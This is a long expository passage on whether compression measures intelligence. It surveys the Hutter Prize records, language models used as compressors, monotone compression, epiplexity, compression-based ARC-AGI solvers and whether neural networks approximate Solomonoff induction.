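AIQI can even learn the wrong thing from demonstrations. In a simplified version of an example by Kim and Lee, pressing button 1 several times in a row earns a reward of 1, and starting with button 1 but then switching earns nothing. Starting with any other button guarantees 0.2. A clumsy demonstrator who tries the sequence completes it only one time in ten. AIQI learns from watching that starting with button 1 earns 0.1 on average, so it chooses another button. AIXI would do better, because it could tell from its model of the game that it can complete the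 sequence itself.

By Legg's theorem, a predictor that can handle many complex patterns must contain a lot of information, which suggests why starting without knowledge is such a handicap. A short program has to acquire that information, and a few million steps of Kuhn poker supply very little that is useful for other tasks. Large neural networks, which some researchers regard as approximations of Solomonoff induction, acquire it by training on huge collections of existing data.

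## Does better compression mean greater intelligence?

Language models learn by minimising log loss on text, and lower log loss means a smaller compressed file. Their success has drawn new attention to an older claim, that a program which compresses text better must be more intelligent. Evidence since 2023 supports a narrower claim, that among similar language models, better compressors tend to score higher on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Outside that group, this correlation often doesn't hold, and some ways to make a file smaller involve no understanding.

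In 1999 Matt Mahoney, a specialist in data compression, proposed next-character prediction as the test of whether a machine is intelligent. In *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning*, Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas (2026) quote his remark that it was "somewhat comforting" to find compression as unsolved as AI. The idea behind the test is that good predictions require knowledge. In *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, Mahoney gives the example of a program that has to tell the likely phrase "recognize speech" from the similar-sounding but unlikely "reckon eyes peach". A program that could calculate the probability of every reply in a conversation could also hold the conversation, by picking replies with those probabilities, and so could pass Turing's imitation test. Unlike Turing's test, a compression test needs only a file, with no human judges, and gives a single number.

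Mahoney started his benchmark in 2006. It ranks programs by how small they can make the first billion bytes of a Wikipedia dump from March of that year. Hutter launched his prize a few months later.

### The Hutter Prize

Entrants to the Hutter Prize must reproduce an extract from Wikipedia byte for byte. Their score is the size of the compression program plus the size of an archive that unpacks itself without any outside data. Any information about Wikipedia that the programmer builds in therefore adds to the total. A new record must be at least 1% smaller than the last, and each 1% reduction earns €5,000.

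At first the extract was 100 million bytes long and the prize fund was €50,000. The baseline was Mahoney's program paq8f, with a total of 18,324,887 bytes. Alexander Rhatushnyak won all four awards between 2006 and 2017 and brought the total down to 15,284,944 bytes, a cut of 17%. In February 2020 the organisers made both the extract and the fund ten times larger. These are the records for the billion-byte file:

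| Date | Program | Entrant | Total bytes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | phda9v1.8 (baseline) | Alexander Rhatushnyak | 116,673,681 | – |
| May 2021 | starlit | Artemiy Margaritov | 115,352,938 | 1.1% |
| July 2023 | fast cmix | Saurabh Kumar | 114,156,155 | 1.0% |
| February 2024 | fx-cmix | Kaido Orav | 112,578,322 | 1.4% |
| September 2024 | fx2-cmix | Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll | 110,793,128 | 1.6% |
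| June 2026 | cmix-lex | Ibrahim Marcouch and Kaido Orav | 109,671,639 | 1.0% |
| 19 July 2026 | cmix-obias | David Freelan | 108,521,870 | 1.0% |
| 24 July 2026 | fx2-cmix-T | Vladimir Ivanov | 100,424,672 | 7.5% |

The Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* argues that a program that beats the existing "dumb" compressors must be smarter than they are. But the rules allow a program that works only on the contest file. The changes in *fx2-cmix*, which won in September 2024, included a new order for the articles and a transformation designed for Wikipedia's format. Putting similar articles next to each other makes the text easier to predict, but the skill is the programmer's, and most of it is useless for any other text.

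### Why large models could not compete

The prize allows 10 GB of memory and no graphics processor (GPU), the chip developers usually use to train neural networks. The time limit depends on the machine's speed and is about 49 hours on one core of the organisers' test laptop. But the size rule alone would exclude any large model. A neural network's parameters usually take two bytes each, so 50 million of them fill 100 million bytes, almost the total size of the current record, before the program has encoded any text. Large language models have thousands of times as many parameters.

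*Towards a Better Hutter Prize* calculates how much text a large model would need to compress to offset its own size. If a model is a terabyte larger than a rival and saves an extra hundredth of a bit on each byte of text, it needs about 800 terabytes of text to make up the difference. The prize uses only one gigabyte. The essay calls the size rule an elegant defence against cheating, because any answers a program has memorised count towards its size, but criticises the contest for having almost no visible influence on mainstream AI in 20 years. It proposes a replacement that would score programs on future edits to Wikipedia, which nobody can memorise, and give every entrant the current champion's predictions, so that only new information would count.

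A compressor can use a neural network without storing its parameters. It starts with an untrained network, uses it to predict the next piece of text, encodes what comes next, and then adjusts the network to make that text more probable. The decompressor starts with the same untrained network and makes the same adjustments as it recovers the text, so the two networks match. The archive needs only the training program and the encoded text. Fabrice Bellard's nncp does this with a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. In March 2026 it led Mahoney's benchmark, which has looser limits than the prize, with a total of 107,261,318 bytes. It took about 67 hours to compress the file and nearly as long to unpack it.

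Ivanov's prize-winning entry of July 2026 is apparently the program that Hurwitz and colleagues call fx2-cmix-transformer. They also list it first on Mahoney's benchmark, at about 97 MB, compared with 323 MB for gzip, a standard compressor. The entry cut the prize record by 8.1 million bytes, about as much as the previous six winners combined. The influence seems to have run mainly from AI research to compression, though Hutter may have hoped that the contest would lead to better AI. Researchers developed transformers for machine translation, and people who write compressors adopted them afterwards.

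The rule against large models makes the prize a fair test of how much a program can learn from a gigabyte of text when it starts with almost nothing. The prize cannot measure what a program could do after training on most of the internet.

### What happens when a language model compresses images

In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) tested large models directly, without the size limit. With arithmetic coding, they used the predictions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, to compress a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech. Chinchilla was trained on text, including Wikipedia, web pages, books and code. The table gives compressed size as a percentage of the original, so lower is better.

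| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| LZMA2 (used in 7zip) | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 |
| PNG (for images) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC (for audio) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Transformer with 3.2 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |
| Chinchilla 70B, counting its parameters | 14,008.3 | 14,048.0 | 14,021.0 |

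The paper's abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% on images and 16.4% on speech. The language model compressed images and audio better than the programs specialised for them. It processed the data in separate pieces of 2,048 bytes, carrying nothing over from one to the next, while the conventional programs in the table could use the whole file.

Chinchilla's result on text is the least surprising, because the model had trained on Wikipedia. Its results on images and speech are better evidence of a general ability. The model probably had no stored knowledge of these images or recordings, so it had to pick up their patterns from the few hundred bytes it had just read. The small transformer had learned only to predict Wikipedia, and it more than doubled the size of the images and the speech when used to compress them.

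Chinchilla's compressed files are 140 times as large as the originals when the model's parameters are included. Someone sending a single file to a friend who doesn't have the model has to count them. A comparison of two models as predictors can leave them out, but then a model gets no penalty for having memorised the test data, so the comparison needs text that neither model has seen.

In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) asked whether a pre-trained network could beat standard compressors when its own size was counted. They trained small transformers, from 0.8 to 40.3 MB, on 165 GB of text, images, audio or mixtures, and tested them on a gigabyte of each kind of data from sources outside the training set. Counting its parameters, the best model compressed audio to 49% of its original size, compared with 54% for FLAC and 51% for Bellard's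 method of training during compression. The transformers beat the standard compressors on all three kinds of data but ran orders of magnitude more slowly.

But these small networks beat the standard compressors only on kinds of data they had trained on. A model trained on text and images did not beat them on audio. Training on one kind of data did not help much with another either. 33 GB of text alone produced a better text compressor than 82.5 GB of text with 82.5 GB of images or audio. Chinchilla's ability to move from text to images therefore did not appear in networks small enough to compress a gigabyte well when their own size is counted. The experiments do not establish whether the networks' size or their training was the reason.

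### Do better compressors score higher on tests?

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), Huang, Zhang and colleagues measured how many bits per character 31 publicly available language models from different organisations needed to encode web pages, code and mathematics papers. They chose text from late 2023 to reduce the chance that the models had already seen it, and gave every model the same limited amount of context. They then compared these measurements with the models' scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, programming and mathematics.

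Bits per character is measured without any questions or answers, yet its correlation with the average score was −0.93, where −1 would mean that all the models lay exactly on a straight line. Compression therefore accounted for about 86% of the variation in scores, and a straight line predicted the average score with a typical error of 3.1 percentage points. Within each of the three subject areas, the correlation was about −0.95.

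The correlation also depended on sensible choices of text and models. It was much weaker when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with the compression of ordinary web pages, or knowledge scores with the compression of code. They left the three Qwen models out of the mathematics calculation because those models gave suspiciously high probabilities to benchmark questions and had probably been trained on them. The three scored better than their compression predicted, as would be expected if their training data included the answers. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) objects that earlier work treated code as a branch of natural language despite its strict syntax and explicit definitions, and argues that code needs a separate test.

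Huang and colleagues call the relationship between compression and test scores a "universal principle", which goes too far. All 31 models they studied were language models trained to predict text, and a developer who uses more data and a larger network will usually improve both. A strong correlation within such a group does not show that compression and intelligence are the same, or that any method of improving one will improve the other. The study also covered only base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. Huang and colleagues point out that this later training stops a model from being a general-purpose compressor. A developer can thus make a model more useful while making it worse at compressing arbitrary text.

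The Hutter Prize provides a counterexample from outside the group. Ivanov's program compresses the Wikipedia file to 10.0% of its original size. Delétang and colleagues report 11.3% for a billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, not counting the size of the parameters, though Chinchilla was limited to processing 2,048 bytes at a time. This doesn't show that the prize-winning program knows more than Chinchilla, since it may not work on any other file.

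Measuring compression takes few resources and works well for comparing similar models. Researchers can replace the test text every month, and a compression test is harder to train for than a fixed list of questions. Its value as a measure of intelligence in general is much less certain.

### When a good compressor is a bad predictor

Arithmetic coding turns any good predictor into a good compressor. Turning a compressor into a predictor is harder because, although its code lengths define a probability for every complete text, calculating the next word's probability from them may take far too long. Delétang and colleagues tried a shortcut with gzip, adding each possible next byte to the data in turn and giving higher probabilities to bytes that made the compressed file grow less. When they used these probabilities to complete half-finished images, the results were much noisier than those from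 the language model Chinchilla.

Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, found the condition that makes the reverse direction, from compressor to predictor, work. They call a compressor monotone if it preserves alphabetical order, so that whenever one text comes before another, its code also comes before the other's code. They proved that one can turn any efficient predictor of the next token (a word or a piece of one) into an efficient monotone compressor that uses, on average, at most 2 extra bits for a complete text. One can also turn any efficient monotone compressor into an efficient predictor with no extra loss.

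Arithmetic coding is already monotone, because it orders the intervals for different texts between 0 and 1. A compressor can be used to predict text because decoding long strings of random bits produces texts with short codes more often than texts with long ones. Since the compressor preserves order, all the strings that decode to texts beginning with "the ca" form one unbroken range. A computer can find each end of that range by binary search, repeatedly halving the region where the end could be, and so count the strings without decoding each one. Dividing the count for "the cat" by the count for "the ca" gives the probability that the next letter is a "t".

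A compressor that does not process a file in order can be useless for prediction. Suppose a file consists of a million bits from a cryptographic random number generator, followed by the 128-bit key that produced them. A compressor can read the key at the end of the file, store only those 128 bits and regenerate the rest from them. A predictor starts at the beginning, so it can only guess the million bits before it reaches the key, and its log loss is about a million bits.

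This example relies on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography assumes that they exist. Mazor and colleagues proved that if they do, an efficient compressor can store some kinds of data in the least possible space, while every efficient predictor has an excess loss that grows in proportion to the length of the data. If no one-way functions exist, even of a slightly weaker kind, any efficient compressor will yield a predictor that is almost as good, whether or not the compressor preserves order.

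The theorem gives a precise meaning to the slogan that language modelling is compression. It also partly explains why gzip predicts so badly, though gzip is also a much weaker compressor than a language model. It implies that compressing data into a small file is not enough for intelligence, because the compressor's knowledge must also be available before the data arrives.

### Noise and hidden simplicity

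A lossless compressor has to reproduce everything, including details that understanding doesn't help predict. Suppose a file contains 900,000 bits of noise and 100,000 bits that a knowledgeable reader could predict. A perfect predictor would shrink this file by only 10%. One that could predict only half of those 100,000 bits would shrink it by 5%, so a large difference in understanding would produce only a small difference in file size.

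A file can look like noise but have a very short description. *The 2026 Algorithmic Information Theory Data Compression Challenge* (Ribeiro, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest with 117 valid entries and 16 files, including protein sequences, source code, astronomical images and Wikipedia text. Entrants could see eight of the files in advance, and the organisers hid the other eight until the end. Programs could use up to 8 GB of memory, and the decompressor could not exceed 1 MB. xEnc3 produced the smallest total, beating a strong reference program by 0.7% in about a seventeenth of the time.

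One of the public files came from a pseudorandom number generator, which turns a short starting number, or seed, into a long sequence that looks random. Standard compressors could not shrink it. One team guessed which generator the organisers had used and had its program try 65,536 possible seeds until one reproduced the file. The program then stored the file in 14 bytes, but it failed on the corresponding hidden file, which came from a different seed.

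The file had low Kolmogorov complexity because a very short program could generate it, which the team discovered and the standard compressors did not. But the team's program captured a fact about that one file, which was useless for the next one. This is a problem for the view that understanding is the same as finding short descriptions. The search was also feasible only because there were so few possible seeds. No computer could try every 128-bit key.

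Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, argue that such cases call for a different measure of information, one that depends on how much computation the observer can do. They consider only programs P that run within a time limit T, and look for the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length, P(X) is the probability it gives to the data X, and E is the average over the data that the source might produce. The sum is the one in Rissanen's minimum description length principle, with a time limit added. Finzi and colleagues then treat its two parts separately. The second part is the time-bounded entropy, the information that remains unpredictable for this observer. The first part, the length of the best program, is the epiplexity, and it measures how much structure the observer can learn.

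A string of repeating 0s and 1s has little time-bounded entropy and little epiplexity. A million coin tosses have a time-bounded entropy of about a million bits but almost no epiplexity, because the best available program is a tiny one that assigns every outcome the same probability. Finzi and colleagues proved that the output of a secure pseudorandom generator looks almost the same as coin tosses to any observer limited to polynomial time, even though a short, fast program produces it. The definition averages over all possible seeds, so a program that stores one seed gains nothing on the others. The team with the 14-byte file ran into the same problem.

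Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training a neural network and tracking its loss. The simpler of their two methods takes the area between the loss curve and its final level. Suppose the loss starts at 3 bits per symbol, falls steadily to 2 over the first million symbols, and then stays there. The area is a triangle of 500,000 bits, which is roughly how much structure the network has learned. The remaining 2 bits per symbol count as noise, at least for that network. On typical data sets, the noise is orders of magnitude larger than the structure.

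Their experiments challenge the idea that better compression means more learning. Presenting the same data in a different order can make it harder to predict, which raises the training loss, yet the network learns more structure and does better on unfamiliar tasks. When the data is easy to predict, a network may compress it well but learn little that is useful for other tasks.

Finzi and colleagues also discuss AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess and Go from the rules alone. The games' rules and the training algorithm have short descriptions, so Kolmogorov complexity implies that the trained network contains very little information. That seems wrong for any observer who could not repeat the training, because the network's knowledge of the games took a lot of computation to produce.

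Epiplexity is a promising correction, but it needs more work. The proofs so far show only that some data sources have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, a lower bound far below what real data seem to have. The practical estimates depend on the type of network and how it is trained. Finzi and colleagues also say that structure learned from one source may be irrelevant to a given task.

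### Solving puzzles by compression

Compression could still be a route to intelligence even if it is an unreliable measure of it. A few researchers have tested this on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that François Chollet introduced in 2019 to test reasoning about unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle usually shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. No two puzzles have the same rule, which makes it hard to prepare for them, and with so few examples many wrong rules will fit. Preferring the rule with the shortest description is a natural way to choose among those that fit.

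CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and colleagues, trains a neural network from scratch on a single puzzle, using no other data, to find a short description of it. According to the ARC Prize, which gave it third place in its 2025 paper awards, CompressARC solves about 20–34% of the puzzles in the original set and about 4% in the harder ARC-AGI-2. The first-place winner, a small network with about 7 million parameters, reached about 45% and 8%. CompressARC's score is remarkable for a system that has never seen another puzzle, and it is probably the clearest evidence that compression alone can produce some reasoning.

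In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger (2026) describe AlexNot, a solver they built without a neural network. It looks for short programs that turn the first grid of each pair into the second, using an evolutionary search that keeps altering the more successful programs and favours those that are both accurate and simple. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time and $0.000035 per puzzle. Case and Danger say this matches the third-best score from the 2025 contest at less than a five-thousandth of the cost. That comparison is loose, because the contest used private puzzles, while anyone building a solver can study the public ones. When they combined AlexNot with the previous year's best neural system, the combined system scored 31.53% in the official contest.

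AlexNot resembles Solomonoff's plan for a machine that searches for short programs. Both need a way to generate candidate rules before they can choose the simpler one. Case and Danger give the search hand-written pattern-matchers based on concepts that nearly all people share, such as movement and counting. These keep the search short enough to finish in 30 seconds, and they work because ARC's designers deliberately built the puzzles from the same concepts.

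## Do large neural networks approximate Solomonoff induction?

Large neural networks learn to predict in a way that resembles Solomonoff induction, but nobody has shown that they share its guarantee. A network that minimises log loss over many tasks learns to predict like a Bayesian mixture of those tasks. If the tasks are the outputs of random programs, the mixture is close to the universal prior. No computable predictor can match Solomonoff induction on every computable sequence, so the open question is how closely a real network can approximate it, and on which data. Researchers gave sharply different answers in 2026.

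### How log loss produces a Bayesian mixture

Suppose that 80% of a network's training sequences come from a program that prints 0s forever, and 20% from one that alternates between 0 and 1. Every sequence starts with a 0. If the network then gives another 0 the probability p, its average loss on the second symbol is

−0.8 log₂ p − 0.2 log₂(1 − p),

which is smallest when p is 0.8. Bayes' rule gives the same forecast to someone who starts with priors of 80% and 20%. If the second symbol is a 1, only the alternating program fits. Every training sequence that began this way continued with a 0, so the network learns to predict a 0 with near certainty. It needs no description of either program, because the frequencies in its training data are already the probabilities of the mixture.

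The same reasoning covers any number of tasks. If a share wᵢ of the training sequences comes from task μᵢ, then a sequence x has probability ξ(x) = Σ wᵢ μᵢ(x), and a predictor's average log loss is lowest when its probabilities equal ξ. The network's parameters stay fixed after training, so it adapts to a new task by using the part of the sequence it has already processed, as a language model does when it picks up a pattern from a few examples in a prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning, and they call training across many tasks meta-learning.

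Training a network toward Solomonoff induction would mean using all programs as tasks, each weighted by 2^(−length). Such data is easy to produce because, by definition, a universal machine running on coin tosses prints sequences with exactly the probabilities of the universal prior M. Drawing a sample requires running only one program, whereas calculating M(x) is impossible because it depends on what every program will eventually print.

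### Training networks on random programs

Grau-Moya, Genewein, Hutter and colleagues (2024) tried this at Google DeepMind in *Learning Universal Predictors*. They generated random programs in BrainPhoque, a minimal language with seven instructions. Each program ran for at most 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and could print up to 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17. These limits make the data computable, and the distribution approaches M as they increase.

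Most random programs print nothing of interest. The team raised the yield of interesting programs by a factor of 137 by making some sequences of instructions more likely than others. They proved that this preserves universality, because under mild conditions, sampling programs unevenly for one universal machine is equivalent to choosing them by fair coin tosses for another. This result helps anyone who wants to favour programs relevant to human tasks, but it also underlies Sterkenburg's complaint that the priors give short programs no special status.

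The team trained five kinds of network, each in three sizes. One was the transformer, and the other four were recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one symbol to the next. The recurrent networks were a plain version, the LSTM (which holds on to information for longer), and two with an added stack or tape for storing symbols. Every network processed 64 million sequences.

Since nobody can compute M, the researchers first needed a test with a known right answer. They trained networks on data from variable-order Markov models, for which context tree weighting, the predictor in Monte-Carlo AIXI, calculates the exact Bayesian mixture. The largest transformer matched its performance and the largest LSTM came close. In the example they show, the transformer's forecasts nearly match the exact ones at every step. This is good evidence that ordinary training can find a Bayesian mixture when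 one is feasible to compute.

A second set of networks learned 15 algorithmic tasks at once, including arithmetic and reversing strings. The large transformer did best by a clear margin.

On sequences generated by random programs, larger networks had lower regret, and all of them beat the team's upper bound on Solomonoff induction's loss. The team calculated this bound from the probability of sampling the program that generated each sequence, after removing its redundant instructions. Beating it was not trivial, because the networks had no access to the program. But M(x) adds up the weights of all programs that print x, and one of these may be much shorter than the program used for the bound. The true Solomonoff loss could therefore be well below both the bound and the networks' loss, by an amount no one can measure.

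Some of what the networks learned carried over to other data. Transformers trained only on random programs became slightly more accurate on the 15 algorithmic tasks, and LSTMs did best on the Markov data. The transformers failed on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times as long as those in training, while the LSTMs performed better. The transformers' failure is a serious shortcoming because an ideal universal predictor improves as a sequence gets longer.

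Depth may also limit what a network can learn. A network that copied a 1,000-step program one step at a time would need about 1,000 layers. Grau-Moya and colleagues point out that transformers can find shortcuts for some computations, and that writing out its reasoning lets a model perform more steps in sequence. They suggest that in-context learning is a sign that large language models roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. Language models have the advantage of training on books, code and conversations, which reflect the tasks people care about. Random programs could in principle print a chess engine or the works of Shakespeare, but almost never will.

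*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed source of random programs with a generator that evolves alongside the predictor. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* points out that a network trained on such data also has to learn which universal machine produced it. The ideal learner would therefore start with a prior over machines as well as programs, and would be as incomputable as Solomonoff's. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya, Hutter and others, 2026), a review in the journal *Entropy*, describes the whole approach as learning to compress data by approximating Bayesian prediction. It identifies a gap in the theory, which assumes that the network can represent the mixture exactly and that training finds it.

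### What a small training error can cost

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, ask what happens if training only comes close to the exact mixture. They measure the approximation by η, the network's extra log loss over a whole sequence compared with that mixture, averaged over all tasks in proportion to their prior weights. Even an extraordinarily good η of 0.001 bits would allow an extra loss of about 1,000 bits on a task with a prior weight of 2⁻²⁰, or roughly one in a million.

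To see how, take a task that always prints the same sequence, and suppose that the sequence's opening is distinctive enough to have a probability of about 2⁻²⁰ in the training mixture. The exact mixture loses about 20 bits on the opening. By then it has all but identified the task, so it predicts the rest almost perfectly. Now change the predictor so that, after this opening, it gives 0 and 1 equal probability for the next 1,048 symbols. Only one training sequence in 1,048,576 starts this way, and each changed prediction adds at most one bit, so the average loss rises by no more than

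1,048 × 1/1,048,576 ≈ 0.001 bits.

But whenever this task comes up, the predictor guesses 1,048 times in a row and loses one bit each time. Its total loss is about 1,070 bits instead of 20.

The extra error from approximation on a task of weight w can be as large as η/w, up to a constant factor. For the universal prior, it can therefore grow like η · 2ᴷ, where K is the task's complexity. Li and Teng proved that no better bound is possible, because errors of this size can occur on infinitely many tasks. Suwandi's bound for agents has the same form, but here the extra error arises in prediction alone, before any agent acts on the forecasts.

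The average case is much better. For test tasks drawn with the same weights as the training tasks, the expected extra log loss is at most η, which is still 0.001 bits. A benchmark that averages over common tasks could therefore show almost no error in a model that fails completely on rare ones. The proof constructs the bad predictor deliberately, so it doesn't establish whether actual networks concentrate their mistakes on rare tasks in this way.

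The theorem also suggests a remedy, which is to make the rare tasks less rare. Suppose a developer devotes 1% of the training data to a neglected family of tasks, and the network again comes within 0.001 bits of the new mixture. On average over that family, its extra loss compared with a mixture built for those tasks alone is then at most

1.58 × (log₂ 100 + 100 × 0.001) ≈ 10.7 bits,

no matter how rare the family was before. This supports Grau-Moya and colleagues' suggestion of combining random programs with real data. Each gives weight to tasks that the other neglects.

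The choice of universal machine can matter more for an approximation than for exact Solomonoff induction. If program lengths on two machines differ by at most c bits, using the wrong machine adds a loss on the order of c bits to exact induction. In Li and Teng's bound, it can also multiply the error η by 4ᶜ. If c is 10, an error of 0.001 bits would become about 1,000 bits, although this is an upper limit and the typical effect may be much smaller.

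### Why data alone cannot choose a prediction

The argument from log loss to the Bayesian mixture also assumes unlimited training data. Grau-Moya and colleagues' networks processed 64 million sequences, but an alphabet of 17 symbols allows about 10³¹⁵ sequences of length 256. For nearly all of them, the training data contain no direct evidence of what should come next. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the networks' good performance on new sequences must therefore depend partly on something other than the data.

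Their starting point is a group of results known as the no-free-lunch theorems. Take functions that turn each whole number from 0 to 18 into another number in that range. You observe that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and you want to know f(0). There are 19¹⁶ functions that fit, about 288 quintillion, and exactly one nineteenth of them give each possible answer. Most people would guess that f(x) = x, so that f(0) is 0. But another function that fits all three observations is the remainder, after division by 19, of

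x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11),

and it gives f(0) = 9.

Statistical learning theory recommends choosing from a small class of functions, because a good fit is then less likely to be a coincidence. This advice does not rule out either answer, because the straight lines and the cubics that begin x³ − 4x² each form a class of 361 functions, and the rival function is one of those cubics. Choosing the class of cubics looks like cheating, and Ebtekar and colleagues ask why. A preference for low-degree polynomials does not answer the question in general, because it does badly on simple rules such as rounding down to the nearest ten.

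Appealing to past experience does not avoid the problem. People have met many straight lines and few contrived cubics, but the same count applies if each past problem is treated as a data point and the next problem as the thing to predict. Any record of past problems is consistent with every possible next one. Appealing to evolution meets the same difficulty. Suppose creatures each compute a randomly chosen function and die when they get a test wrong. The survivors of three tests will pass the fourth only one time in 19, unless the original population already favoured some functions over others.

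Some initial preference is therefore unavoidable. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that universal induction is the only known way to choose one, provided that one measures simplicity from the learner's own position. A person could specify the text of *Hamlet* with the entire play, a compressed file, a short command that downloads it, or just the title. The title is enough for someone who knows the play. Similarly, a program of many megabytes is simple for a learner that can fetch it with one line of code, but the learner cannot obtain next year's share prices, however briefly someone who knew them could write them down.

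Let q be everything the learner can look up, and let M(x | q) be the universal prior on a machine with access to q. For any rival predictor with code p,

regret on x ≤ log₂ M(x | p, q) − log₂ M(x | q) + c,

where c depends only on the machine. The difference between the two logarithms is the number of bits that access to p would save in describing the data x. The older bound charged for the whole length of the rival's code, however little of it concerned the data. If reading a megabyte of code would save only 200 bits in describing the data, the new bound is about 200 bits plus the constant. A rival can also contain any quantity of random numbers without affecting the bound, because they reveal nothing about x.

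This is a better account of what a universal predictor can guarantee. It makes large constants much less of a problem, and it explains why it doesn't matter if a program with the answers written into it predicts better. But the guarantee is only comparative. Ebtekar and colleagues accept that their predictor may be inaccurate, and claim only that no realistic alternative would do substantially better. The proof still relies on the inequality that holds for any positive weights, so it doesn't resolve Sterkenburg's doubts about Occam's razor. The theorem also concerns a predictor with unlimited computing time, not a neural network, and whether a network has a similar bias is an empirical question.

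### Do networks prefer simple functions?

Mathematicians have long known that a large enough network can approximate practically any function. Ebtekar and colleagues note that a histogram can too, so this ability does not explain why networks generalise. An explanation has to account for why training tends to find, among all the functions that fit the training data, one that also fits new data.

In *Deep Neural Networks Have an Inbuilt Occam's Razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied this question in untrained networks. They used Boolean functions, which turn a list of yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no output. With seven inputs, such a function is a table of 128 entries, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, and almost all of them look random. A network that favoured none of them could not generalise. But a network with random parameters is far more likely to compute a given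 simple function than a given complex one.

Each extra bit of complexity roughly doubles the number of functions, so a weak bias towards simple functions would still leave most of the total probability on complex ones. Mingard and colleagues found that the bias was strong enough to cancel this growth. When they weakened it by changing how they set the initial parameters, the networks generalised less well. They also found that each function's probability before training, combined with how well it fitted the data, accurately predicted which functions training would find.

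Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues argue more broadly in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (2024) that neural networks and real-world data are both biased toward low complexity, and that this is why one type of model can work in so many areas. They found that networks designed for images could compress data sets from unrelated fields, and that language models tended to generate simple sequences even with random parameters. Ebtekar and colleagues don't dispute the findings, but they ask what the complexity is relative to. An appeal to networks' past success with real data is also open to the no-free-lunch argument about past problems.

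The bias may arise because simple functions occupy more of the parameter space. If a function needs only a few of a network's neurons, switching off the outputs of the others lets their incoming connections take any values without changing the result. Buzaglo and colleagues proved in 2024 that if a much narrower network can compute a function, that function occupies a disproportionately large region of a wide network's parameter space. This is consistent with experiments in which researchers chose parameters at random until a network fitted its training data, and found that it generalised well. In 2026, Arthur Jacot linked the overall size of the parameters in one type of deep network to the size of the smallest circuit that computes the same function. His result holds under certain assumptions, and nobody yet knows whether ordinary training keeps the overall size of the parameters small.

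These results fall well short of showing that neural networks approximate the universal prior. A narrow network resembles a small circuit, which does a fixed amount of computation, while a short program can run for a billion steps. No one has proved that networks favour short programs in general, or that the bias in parameter space persists under practical training methods. The measurements are also limited because Mingard and colleagues estimated complexity with a Lempel–Ziv compressor, which looks for repeated patterns and would rate the digits of pi as complex, even though a short program can generate them. The evidence therefore supports a bias towards regular functions, but is weaker for a bias towards functions that are simple only in Kolmogorov's sense.

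### Are language models only statistical compressors?

Ebtekar and colleagues think there is evidence that the most advanced AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. Zenil (2026) had taken the opposite view several months earlier, in January, arguing in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* that language models learn correlations in their training data and cannot discover the mechanisms that produced them. In a heavily revised version of the paper, he argues more precisely that log loss rewards a model for matching the distribution of its training data and does not give more weight to shorter programs.

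That is correct, but it does not settle the matter, because the prior weights can come from the training data. When Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on the output of random programs, the preference for short programs was already in the data. Human text contains different weights, which depend on what people write about, and the network adds any bias of its own. Every language model is also part of Solomonoff's mixture, because the mixture includes every computable predictor, so the comparison is informative only if it is about behaviour.

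The revised paper includes such a test, based on the regret bound, which limits how far a mixture can fall behind any predictor it contains. Zenil built an exact mixture of 177,591 small sequence-generating programs, weighted by length, and compared it with the Krichevsky–Trofimov code, a simple counting rule that forecasts each symbol from how often it has appeared so far. The leaves of Monte-Carlo AIXI's context trees use the same rule. Because Zenil included the rule in the mixture with a weight of 10%, the mixture can trail it by at most log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. On its worst sequence, it trailed by 3.316 bits.

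He then measured 26 open language models with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters on sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. None stayed within the limit of 3.32 bits. After 24 symbols of each model's worst sequence, the best model trailed the counting rule by 4.5 bits, the median model by 36.5 and the worst by 128. On sequences of up to 256 symbols, the gap stopped growing at between about 7 and 13 bits for the three models closest to the limit, but kept growing for three others.

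The figure of 3.32 bits depends on an arbitrary 10% weight. A mixture that gave the counting rule a weight of one in a thousand would be guaranteed to trail it by no more than about ten bits. On this evidence, the three best models behaved like mixtures that give the rule a weight between 1 in 128 and 1 in 8,192, while the three that kept falling further behind it showed no fixed limit. The three best models' worst sequences were purely random digits, which helps to explain the result. Long runs of random digits are presumably uncommon in training text, so a model could predict them badly with little effect on its average loss, as Li and Teng's theorem allows.

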